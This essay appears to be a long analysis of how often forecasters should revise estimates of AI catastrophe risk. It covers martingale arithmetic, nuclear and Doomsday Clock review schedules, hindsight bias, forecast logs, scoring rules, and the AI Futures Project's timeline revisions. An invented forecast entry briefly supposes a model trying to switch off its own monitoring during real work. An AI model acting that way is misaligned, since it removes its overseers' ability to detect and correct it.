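In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, the AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa argues that a well-calibrated P(doom) would change very often. Suppose a credence starts at 50% and moves up or down one point at a time until it reaches 0% or 100%. Its starting uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and each step adds 0.01² = 0.0001 of movement. Expected movement equals starting uncertainty, so the credence takes 0.25/0.0001 = 2,500 steps on average. If the evidence arrives evenly over the next ten years, that is four or five changes a week. The average is 1,600 steps for a credence that starts at 20% and 99 for one that starts at 1%.

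Kwa expected the evidence to arrive less evenly, with a few large events accounting for much of the movement. He thought an ideal market price would move by a point in perhaps half of all weeks.

The main objection is that the martingale property fixes the expected total of the squared changes but doesn't require equal steps. A credence that moved ten points at a time would need only 25 steps. A commenter named Lawrence gave a more extreme case, in which a catastrophe has a 50% chance of coming within ten years, could come at any moment, and gives no warning. A forecaster's estimate would then fall by about 0.05 points a week at first and about 0.2 points a week near the end. Only the catastrophe itself would change the estimate by more than a point, so the expected number of weeks with a change that large is one half.

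The averages are also a poor guide to the typical path. Starting from 1%, half of all paths end at zero after one step, and a small number of very long paths raise the average to 99 steps.

Kwa replied that even when news is uneven, there can still be plenty of small changes. For example, the S&P 500 often moves by 1% in a week, but by 10% only a couple of times a decade. He and Lawrence later agreed that there are reasonable models on both sides, but that a sufficiently well-informed forecaster would almost never be completely without warning. They also advised against aiming for a one-point change every week, because fixating on individual news articles is a poor way to think about the question.

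Kwa is probably right that evidence about AI comes in many small pieces. One reply to his post describes how a new model's test results appear first, then the public tries it, and over the following months researchers study whether they can supervise it and understand how it works. But his headline figure depends heavily on starting at 50% and learning everything within ten years. A forecaster who starts at 10% and expects the evidence to arrive evenly until 2100 needs 900 one-point changes in 888 months, or about one a month.

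An ideal credence can change much more often than a person should review it. On Kwa's simplest assumptions, the credence moves by 2,500 squared points in 120 months, or about 21 a month. With a review cost of 18, the interval model gives a review interval of 1.3 months, so even a forecaster whose ideal estimate changes four or five times a week should review it only about every six weeks.

The argument is more useful as a check on whether a forecaster is changing an estimate too much. One commenter noticed that his P(doom) often moved by five points within one to three weeks. Starting from 50%, he should expect about 100 five-point changes over ten years, or ten a year, but he was making between 17 and 52 a year. He concluded that he was moving too much, though he attributed most of it to rethinking old arguments, which the calculation doesn't account for.

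### Schedules that institutions keep

Nuclear power has the most developed system for keeping a catastrophic risk estimate current. A plant's probabilistic safety assessment models how equipment failures and human errors could combine to damage the reactor core. Its main output is a frequency, such as one core-damage accident in 100,000 years of operation. In 1999 guidance, the International Atomic Energy Agency called an assessment "living" if the operator keeps updating it to match the plant's current design and operation. Many plants also use a risk monitor, software that recalculates the risk when, for example, a pump is out of service for maintenance.

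Engineers can do this because they have a detailed model of the plant and decades of data on how often pumps fail. AI forecasters have neither, but they can still copy the practice of keeping inputs separate, as Carlsmith did with his six premises. When one input changes, they can then update the total without reassessing everything else.

The Doomsday Clock is much better known but gives no probability. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), its Science and Security Board sets the clock every year. In January 2026 the board moved it from 89 seconds to 85, the closest it has ever been to midnight. The seconds are a metaphor for danger and aren't tied to any event, period or scale, so nobody can work out how much likelier the board thinks disaster has become. The Bulletin counts 27 moves since 1947, or about one every three years.

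The Bulletin has also used both triggers and regular meetings to review the clock. According to a Bulletin FAQ that TRANSCEND reposted, Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor who first had charge of the clock, moved it from seven minutes to three after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949. Since Rabinowitch's death in 1973, the board has met twice a year to discuss events. The clock stayed at seven minutes throughout the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which was over within weeks, and its next move, in 1963, was away from midnight. Missing the crisis is a serious failure if the clock is meant to show the danger of war in the coming month, but a minor one if it is meant to show the danger over decades.

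The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, began as a yearly publication, but that soon proved too slow. The first edition appeared in January 2025. By October, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) had explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why it already needed an update. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of problems that take experts hours or days, had risen from about 10% to about 25% since January. They also observed that people quickly get used to startling abilities, which makes it hard to judge how fast AI is improving. A reviewer can guard against this by comparing today's systems with those at the last review instead of with last week's.

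The International AI Safety Report's new updates were to be shorter and focused on critical developments, according to AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The first appeared on 15 October and covered capabilities, and the second followed six weeks later and covered safeguards and risk management. The project synthesises scientific evidence for policymakers, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025). It gives them expert judgements but no probability of its own for an AI catastrophe.

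The full reports have been timed to international summits. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (2026) came out on 3 February 2026, ahead of a summit in India later that month. BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) dates the next summit to 21 and 22 June 2027. A third edition timed to that summit would come about sixteen months after the second, even though the team had found twelve months too long.

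AI developers issue some risk reports on a schedule and others in response to events. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. In its policy as revised in February 2026, Anthropic promised a risk report every three to six months. Developers also publish a technical document, often called a system card or model card, when they release a model. Most of their conclusions about catastrophe are expressed in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage, for instance, called the risk very low but not completely negligible.

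Documents tied to public releases can miss what is happening inside a company. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic estimated in its system card for Opus 5.5 that its AI progress had sped up by a factor of at least 1.5. A later card, for Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. Six weeks after the Opus card, METR's investigation put the factor at about 1.9, as Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR said its figure was higher than the Haiku card's because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

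The sequence 1.5, 1.7, 1.9 does not clearly show a rapid climb, because METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes both earlier figures. A reader who revised a timeline forecast three times in those six weeks would mostly have been responding to wider coverage of the same progress.

### A forecast that aged in eighteen days

Some forecasts go out of date too quickly for any of these schedules. On 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute opened a LEAP survey that asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured in human working time. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public.

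On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In eighteen days, AI had made 1.6 of the 1.9 hours of progress that the median expert expected by December, and had already passed the public's forecast.

Because the question concerned the longest task by the end of the year, the answer could no longer be less than 3.1 hours. Suppose a forecaster with a median of 3.4 hours had put 40% of her probability below 3.1. She should remove that 40% and scale up the rest, as she would when a forecast date passes, which moves her median to her old 70th percentile. That is probably still too low, since such an early result also suggests that progress is faster than she thought.

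A quarterly review could have left the old number in place until July. A review triggered by METR's results would have caught the change at once, but its timing would have depended on which models METR tested and when. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks and that METR may skip some models. When METR added the Mythos result, it had no measurements for three other recent models, including GPT-5.5. Between March 2025 and May 2026 it added results on 15 dates, with gaps of one day to ten weeks. One further update, in March 2026, corrected a calculation mistake and could have triggered a review when nothing about AI had changed.

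Single results are also very noisy. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours at 50% reliability, had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR has since warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. A sensible trigger for review would therefore require the lower end of the interval to cross a threshold, or a second test to produce a similar result.

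Frequent updating doesn't help if the measure itself is a poor guide. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that this is true of METR's chart. He uses data from inside OpenAI to show that, between June and October, the length of real work tasks that AI could complete at 80% reliability grew much more slowly than extrapolations of the chart predicted. A forecaster who had followed every new METR result would have been up to date on the benchmark but might have overestimated AI's usefulness at work.

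The Mythos result should have had little effect on a risk estimate for 2100. The LEAP experts' median risk estimate is eight percentage points higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow. If the result led a forecaster to raise her probability of rapid progress by five percentage points, her overall risk estimate would rise by 0.05 × 8, or 0.4 points. It therefore makes sense to review short-range capability forecasts monthly, or whenever a result appears, and the overall risk estimate less often. The AI Futures Project updates its timeline forecasts quarterly.

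### Letting AI systems do the reviewing

AI systems greatly reduce the time needed for frequent reviews. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a human forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, estimates that a language model can do a week of the forecaster's research in half an hour, which is 80 times faster if a week means 40 hours.

In the interval model, dividing c by 80 shortens the best interval from three months to about ten days and cuts the average loss from 12 to 1.3. The difference, 10.7, is the square of an error of about 3.3 points. So the automated review is better than a slow, careful human review unless its answers are typically more than about 3.3 points further from the ideal estimate than the human review's.

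AI systems would pass easily on ordinary questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, was the first to rank above the median superforecaster on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In a survey the institute had published only that February, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028. In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth places in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament with hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

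The ForecastBench comparison is indirect because the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and newer AI systems answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust for the difference statistically. *The copier line* (2026) reports that only 57 resolved market questions went into the superforecasters' score. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the matter, raised a further objection before the July results. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that the resolved questions were mostly short-range and rich in data, and that the benchmark doesn't test updated forecasts. An automated review of AI risk would need to be good at updating.

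AI progress is also unusually hard for these systems to forecast. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. Some experts count these underestimates as a single large miss, because all AI capabilities tend to advance together, and expect no lasting bias. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from past frequencies works badly when a technology is changing this fast. Users can't correct the problem simply by telling a system to assume that powerful AI is coming soon. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute say the system then raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what the assumption implies.

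An automated forecaster that reads the news every day may also react to the volume of coverage. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) examines how additional news can make language models' forecasts less accurate. One of the prompts in its experiments includes a warning that coverage of a possibility isn't evidence that it will happen. A human reader can make the same mistake by counting the verification of the Riemann proof once for every newspaper that reports it, but a machine can repeat the mistake across thousands of newspapers.

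A system can make accurate forecasts without revising them coherently. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that searches for evidence step by step and revises its probability after each step. On 400 past ForecastBench questions, it outscored the leading methods of the time. But its language model proposes each new probability directly, and the paper acknowledges that the results may not meet the consistency conditions for Bayesian updating. Accuracy fell when the researchers had the model estimate likelihoods and applied Bayes' rule explicitly. A user might reasonably rely on such a system's latest number but give little weight to a two-point change since yesterday.

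Forecasts need dates even when they are easy to produce. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares the forecasts of political experts, Metaculus users and three AI systems. One AI system's forecasts were from 16 June, while the Metaculus figures were from 11 August, eight weeks later. Some of the difference between those two sets could therefore reflect news from the intervening weeks.

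Automation does make one new check possible. According to Hindustan Times, developers can give a system only the information available on some past date and see how different instructions would have changed its forecast. Someone tracking AI risk could run this year's system on last year's news, and last year's system on this year's news. Comparing these results with the two original forecasts would separate the effect of a new method from the effect of new evidence, which in Robins's case took a step-by-step reconstruction. Later information is difficult to keep out of such tests. The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* needed four layers of protection against it, and no search filter can remove what a model learned in training.

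## What should a forecaster write down?

A forecaster who reviews an estimate every few months needs to know what the old one was and why she held it. She can't rely on memory, because people who learn how something turned out tend to believe they expected it. Psychologists call this hindsight bias.

### Remembering a forecast

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the original experiments. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. He asked them for the probability of each of four outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups read it with an extra sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the actual one. For three of those four groups, the sentence was false.

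Students who read only the account gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who also read that the British had won gave it 57%. Across six versions of the experiment, naming an outcome raised the average probability students gave it in all 24 comparisons, by a mean of 10.8 percentage points. False outcomes had this effect too, so the students weren't just learning from what had really happened.

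In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome but asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. On average, they still rated that outcome 9.2 points more likely than students who hadn't been told it.

*I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) tested how well people remember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Israeli students gave probabilities for 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao. Some time after the trips, the researchers asked them, without warning, to recall the probabilities they had given and write them down.

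Among students whose errors leaned one way or the other, about three-quarters remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months, and three to six months is about the usual gap between reviews of an AI forecast. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which could be chance.

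Fischhoff and Beyth's fitted line implies that a student who had given an event a 10% chance would typically remember giving it about 58% if it then happened. That figure is rough because few such unlikely events happened. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence saw something similar in intelligence analysts, who rarely seem, or let themselves seem, very surprised by events.

Later studies mostly support the existence of hindsight bias, though not uniformly. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found a larger effect, 0.60. But *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) repeated the same experiment with 431 Brazilians and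 found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of only 0.12.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication and two failed ones. The second failure may be the Brazilian study again, since the two summaries have nearly identical key sentences.

Chen's and Seda's teams both asked people to imagine not knowing an outcome. The evidence on remembering one's own forecast looks more consistent. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found hindsight bias again when the same people answered before and after learning the outcome. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people's memories of their expectations moved 7.2 points towards the outcome, even though they rated that outcome as less foreseeable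 than before.

According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect on it, but helping them reconstruct their earlier point of view might reduce it.

Hindsight bias can lead a forecaster to underestimate how much a piece of news should change her views on AI risk. Suppose she gave a 5% chance to an AI solving a Millennium problem in 2026, but after it happens she remembers giving 50%. She will think the proof can at most double any of her other credences, when it could justify raising one up to twentyfold.

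### A complete entry

For each forecast, a forecaster should write down the exact question, any conditions, the date, the probability, the main reasons, the method, what would change the estimate, and the date of the next review. If she is forecasting an arrival date, she should record a full distribution, or at least the probability of arrival by each of several dates. With only a median, she can't work out later how far it should have moved because time passed.

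A forecaster's record of her method includes the version of any spreadsheet, statistical model or AI system that helped produce the forecast, so that she can rerun the old version if she later changes the tool.

Here are two invented entries for the same AI risk estimate, the second made three months after the first. "Advanced AI" means AI that matches the best humans at every cognitive task.

| | 1 December 2026 | 1 March 2027 |
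|---|---|---|
| Kind of entry | New question | Revision |
| Question | Will AI directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, ending by 31 December 2050? | Same wording |
| Conditions | None. Futures without advanced AI count | Same |
| Arrival of advanced AI | 30% by the end of 2030, 50% by 2035, 80% by 2050 | Confirmed |
| Risk by 2050 if it arrives | 10% | 9% |
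| Probability | 0.80 × 10% = 8% | 0.80 × 9% = 7.2% |
| Main reasons | Progress is fast, and developers can't reliably check what a model is trying to do. No AI has yet caused mass deaths | The report described in December did not appear. Elapsed time alone is worth less than 0.1 points |
| Method | Two-part calculation, version 1, no AI assistance | Same |
| What would change it | A leading developer reports by the end of February that a model tried to switch off its own monitoring during real work (20% likely). If so, raise the 10% to 14%. If not, lower it to 9% | The same report by the end of May (20% likely). If so, raise the 9% to 13%. If not, lower it to 8% |
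| Next review | 1 March 2027 | 1 June 2027 |

The most useful line is the one on what would change the estimate. In December, her expected conditional risk after the review was 0.20 × 14% + 0.80 × 9% = 10%, which matched her estimate at the time, so her plan was consistent. In March, a reader can see that she lowered the figure for a reason she had named in advance, and by the amount she had chosen then.

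She should be free to depart from the plan if she learns something it didn't allow for. Suppose she discovers in February that developers have stopped publishing reports of this kind. The absence of reports would then be much weaker evidence of safety, and she might reasonably stay at 10%. She should record the departure and the reason for it.

### Revision, confirmation, correction, new question

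The March entry is a revision because the forecaster's probability changed. If the same review had left it at 8%, she would have entered 8% again as a confirmation. Without that entry, nobody could tell whether she had checked the estimate in March or forgotten about it since December.

A correction fixes a mistake in the record without any change of mind. Suppose she typed 72% in March instead of 7.2% and noticed in April. She should add an April entry that identifies the mistake and gives the right number for March. Otherwise, the jump to 72% and back would add about 0.8 to her total movement, more than ten times what someone at 8% should expect over the life of the question. A reader could easily conclude that she overreacts to news.

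If a forecaster changes the deadline from 2050 to 2100, or the outcome from "kills more than 10% of humanity" to "causes human extinction", she has a new question and should start a new series. She can answer both questions on the day of the switch so that readers can compare the two series. Robins didn't do this when the end date of his estimate changed.

Old entries have to stay as they were, even the embarrassing ones. A forecaster who revises her old reasons in light of later events brings hindsight bias into the document meant to keep it out. Even an honest edit stops readers from checking whether she followed her plan. Leaving out an entry can also mislead them, as when Robins left out the 8% from his debate.

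A forecaster can change a private file without anyone noticing, so the file gives other people little evidence of what the forecaster originally wrote. Publishing each entry on the day it is written, or keeping the record in software that saves every version, mostly solves this problem.

### How forecasting platforms score a record

Forecasting platforms keep a forecast active until its author replaces it. Once the outcome is known, Good Judgment Open calculates a Brier score for each day a user had an active forecast, then averages the daily scores, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. Metaculus also averages scores over time, to reward people for updating.

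Suppose a question is open for 100 days. A forecaster starts at 30%, and after 20 days news arrives that makes 80% the right answer. The event eventually happens. On the 0-to-1 scale, each day at 30% scores (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49 and each day at 80% scores (1 − 0.80)² = 0.04.

| When she moves to 80% | Days at 30% | Days at 80% | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 20 | 80 | 0.13 |
| 30 days late | 50 | 50 | 0.265 |
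| Never | 100 | 0 | 0.49 |

Being a month late makes her score twice as bad. But this overstates the usual cost of delay, because it looks only at the case in which the event happens. If it doesn't happen, she scores 0.53 for moving at once and 0.365 for moving late, so her slowness helps her. Averaged over both outcomes, the delay costs:

0.80 × (0.265 − 0.13) − 0.20 × (0.53 − 0.365) = 0.075

You can get the same answer by squaring the gap between her forecast and the right one, 0.50² = 0.25, and multiplying by the 30% of days on which the gap existed. Because the gap is squared, a five-point gap over the same month would bring only a hundredth of the penalty, so forecasters don't need to rush to enter small revisions.

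The platforms treat the days before a person's first forecast differently. Good Judgment Open doesn't score those days, so someone who waits until the answer is nearly obvious can get an excellent average. Atanasov and colleagues report that the organizers of the earlier research tournament filled in those days with the average score of other forecasters in the same group, so late starters gained nothing on the days they had missed.

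Daily averaging can also reward people for misstating what they believe. Sempere and Lawsen, in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, point out that Good Judgment Open's rule isn't "proper", meaning that an honest forecast doesn't always get the best expected score. A small example shows how this can happen. A question runs for two days, and the event has a 10% chance of happening on the first day and no chance on the second. If it happens, the question closes and the first day's forecast is the whole score. If it doesn't, that forecast is only half the score. Her best first-day forecast is then:

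0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5) = 18%

A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% can sometimes do better by entering 18%. Sempere and Lawsen also criticize Metaculus tournaments that pay only the top few places, because these encourage people to distort their probabilities and withhold information. A platform's history therefore reliably records what people entered, which may differ from what they believed.

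Some platform scores don't depend on when people update. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* also describes "spot" scores, which use only the forecast in place at a particular moment.

Metaculus has historically used logarithmic scores instead of Brier scores because they distinguish better between extreme probabilities. If an event happens, forecasts of 0.1% and 1% get almost the same Brier scores, 0.998 and 0.980. A logarithmic score is based on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so these two forecasts score as far apart as forecasts of 10% and 100%. This matters for AI catastrophe, where many disagreements are about small probabilities. But Metaculus doesn't accept probabilities below 0.1%, so the median superforecaster of 2022 couldn't have entered their 0.01% for an AI catastrophe by 2030.

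Metaculus plots users' forecasts over time alongside the community's. Good Judgment Open shows a feed of dated forecasts with any attached comments. Fatebook, a free tool for personal predictions, keeps a dated list of the forecasts made on each question and lets users write their own questions and keep them private. That makes it the most convenient of the three for a personal risk estimate with unusual wording. On any of them, the forecaster would have to record her method and her plan for changing the estimate in a comment or a separate file.

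### Scoring a question that has no answer yet

Nobody can use any of this to judge the invented estimate above before the question resolves. By the end of 2050, the estimate will have stood, in one version or another, for almost 9,000 days, and until then nobody can calculate the score for even the first day. If no catastrophe happens, whoever entered the lowest number will have the best score for every day, even if they chose it without thinking.

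The shorter forecasts can be scored much sooner. In December the forecaster gave a 20% chance that a developer's report would appear by the end of February. It didn't, so that forecast scores 0.04. If she adds a few such forecasts to every entry, she will have dozens of scores within a few years. Those scores will show how well she predicts the evidence she cares about, but not whether she draws the right conclusion about catastrophe from it.

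Atanasov and colleagues suggest that the way forecasters update their forecasts could identify the skilled ones when outcomes are far off, as with disruptive technologies. A dated record makes these habits easy to see, but their link to skill may not hold for forecasts about 2050.

Another substitute is to ask forecasters what a panel will say on a future date, then score them against the panel's answer. This allows even a vague question, such as one about "the general level of AI progress", to be scored, but forecasters are then predicting the panel's opinion rather than progress itself.

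### When 23% wasn't a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute ran into this problem with LEAP, its expert panel. The first survey wave described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. Respondents then predicted "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%.

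When the institute published the results in November 2025, it reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics on an online forum objected that the experts had predicted a share of votes, which isn't a probability. A candidate whom everyone expects to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

The same answer can come from people with quite different beliefs. LEAP scores this question by squared error, so the best answer is the average share a forecaster expects. Suppose one expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She thinks that 90% of the panel would recognize it if it happened, and that 15% would choose "rapid" even if it didn't. Her best answer is:

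0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 15% = 22.5%

Another expert gives rapid progress a 25% chance and thinks that 80% of the panel would choose rapid progress if it happened and 4% would if it didn't. His best answer is therefore 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 4% = 23%. The two experts' answers are almost identical, although he thinks rapid progress is two and a half times as likely as the other expert does.

Few people would do this calculation in the middle of a long survey. One superforecaster on the panel said he had misread the question, and others probably did too. So the published answers are probably a mix of vote shares and probabilities, in unknown proportions.

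The critics also objected that panelists had to pick one of three scenarios and couldn't reject them all, so even a true probability would only be the chance that "rapid" was the closest match. One critic thought that even the slow scenario described an implausible amount of progress. One of the report's authors replied that some panelists thought that much progress had already happened.

On 25 November the institute corrected its announcement and report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Its research director, Ezra Karger, defended the question. He said the institute wanted a forecast it could score, and in 2030 people may well disagree about which scenario came true. He gave the example of a stubborn panelist, Bob, who will call progress rapid whatever happens but can still give a useful forecast of what his peers will say. Karger also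 thought the error did not greatly affect the results, because each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence.

He has a point about the report as a whole, since this was one question out of 18. But it was the one that came closest to asking experts how likely transformative AI was by 2030, and people often quote a single number without the rest of a report. The correction made the description accurate but didn't give readers the probability they wanted. One critic's proposal would have provided both by asking panelists for their own probability of each scenario and, separately, for a forecast of the panel's verdict that the institute could score.

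The mistake carries over into anything calculated from the number. The earlier calculation from LEAP's answers, which gave a rough overall risk of 3.8%, used 23% as the probability of rapid progress. If the experts' real probability was 10%, the same calculation gives 2.8%, and if it was 25%, it gives 4%.

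## What does a regular review look like in practice?

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, keeps one of the most detailed public records of how AI forecasts change, though it covers timelines rather than risk. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post the group published in January 2026, lists medians going back to 2018. When a reader asked in the comments how P(doom) had changed over the same period, one of the forecasters replied that he didn't track it closely, and that bad news about governance and good news about technical work had roughly cancelled out in his mind.

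The group forecasts three main milestones. An Automated Coder is AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI that such a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which the group also calls AGI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

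### Eight years of medians

The first table gives the median AGI forecasts of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland. The April 2026 row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the group announced that month.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | |
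| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | | 2035 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The second table covers the two narrower milestones.

| Milestone | Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
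| Automated Coder | January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| Automated Coder | April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | August 2026 | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |

Comparing figures from different tables would misstate how much a forecast had changed. Kokotajlo's January 2026 median for AGI was two and a half years later than his April median for Automated Coder, but his median for each milestone had moved by only about a year and a half.

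The oldest rows are reconstructions. For example, in 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and the group later guessed that this meant a median of 2070. The definitions also vary. Lifland's forecast of 2060 was for "transformative AI", while one of Kokotajlo's statements behind the 2027 entries was about automating 99% of remote jobs.

Some of the reasons for the changes are missing too. Lifland writes that he forgets why his median moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, though he thinks it was partly because he had spent time around people with shorter timelines. At least some of that three-year change may therefore be opinion drift, unless those people also had better arguments. In a more useful note from February 2025, Kokotajlo credited his move from 2027 to 2028 mainly to an argument that Lifland and another colleague were developing. He added that he probably found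 it convincing because of events such as a slowdown in gains from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model.

### A new model in December 2025

On 31 December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the statistical model behind its forecasts. *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full coding automation about three to five years later than the previous model did. Much of the difference came from a change in the modelling, made because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up AI research before it could do all the coding.

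The forecasters' own estimates changed much less that winter. Lifland's median for AGI stayed at 2035 because he had already revised it in November, after seeing the new model's intermediate results. Kokotajlo's median moved from around 2030 to December 2030.

Both men apply their own judgment to the model's results before publishing a forecast. In April 2025, two versions of the old model gave 2027 and 2028 for a milestone slightly harder than the Automated Coder. Lifland put his own median at 2030, partly to allow for the model being "confused", so part of the new model's shift only brought it closer to his existing view. In January 2026 he again adjusted the results, placing the Automated Coder a year and a half later than the model did and AGI a year and a half earlier. He thought the model was too slow in the later stages because it left out automated hardware research and wider automation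 of the economy.

Newspapers reported the new model as a retreat. The Guardian wrote in its headline that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity", which turned a capability forecast into a forecast of harm. In a January post, the group objected mostly to the comparisons behind such stories. Some articles compared the old modal year (the single most likely one) with a new median. Some also mistook the date on the model's website for Kokotajlo's view, when it came from Lifland's settings.

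Since the scenario's publication, Kokotajlo's own median forecast for AGI had moved later by about two and a half years, and Lifland's by about three and a half. Comparing the 2027 in the scenario's title with Lifland's January 2035 would have overstated the delay, putting it at about eight years.

The group had made it easy to mistake 2027 for its median forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland explains that 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, but that the median had moved later by the time they published. Moving the story to 2028 would have taken a lot of work. *Introducing AI 2027*, the announcement on Astral Codex Ten in April 2025, says that changing it "would be annoying" and suggests reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. When the story came out, its date was already a year earlier than the median of Kokotajlo,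 its lead author. The note at the top of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) explaining that 2027 was only the modal year dates from that November.

The group wrote to the publications. One replied, and denied that anything was wrong with its article.

### April 2026: faster coding

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's Automated Coder median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The forecasting model still relied on METR's time horizons, the length of software tasks that AI can complete. Three new AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had continued the fast recent trend, and METR had revised its method. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years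 of human work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

A rough calculation separates his two changes. If the starting horizon is 1.5 hours, about the record that April, and a working year is 2,000 hours, then a three-year horizon is about 12 doublings away and a one-year horizon is 10.4.

| Doubling time | Horizon needed: 3 years | Horizon needed: 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 66 months | 57 months |
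| 4 months | 48 months | 42 months |

Taken separately, the faster doubling moves the forecast 18 months earlier and the lower bar moves it nine months earlier. The group's full model lets growth accelerate, so its dates are earlier than these, but the proportions show where the revision came from. Most of it came from a measured trend that outsiders can check, and the rest from one man's impression of one model, which may be right but is harder to verify.

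The group also gave some weight to the fact that researchers at AI companies kept predicting that AI research would soon be automated. It reasoned that if nobody at those companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt one was coming. The group thus followed the rule that Spee's witch-hunters broke, since it would have counted the absence of such predictions against its view. It also acknowledged that many other researchers expect automation to take longer.

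### August 2026: extrapolating the speed-up

The next quarterly update appeared on 16 August, and the dates in it hardly moved. They became slightly earlier, while the method changed considerably.

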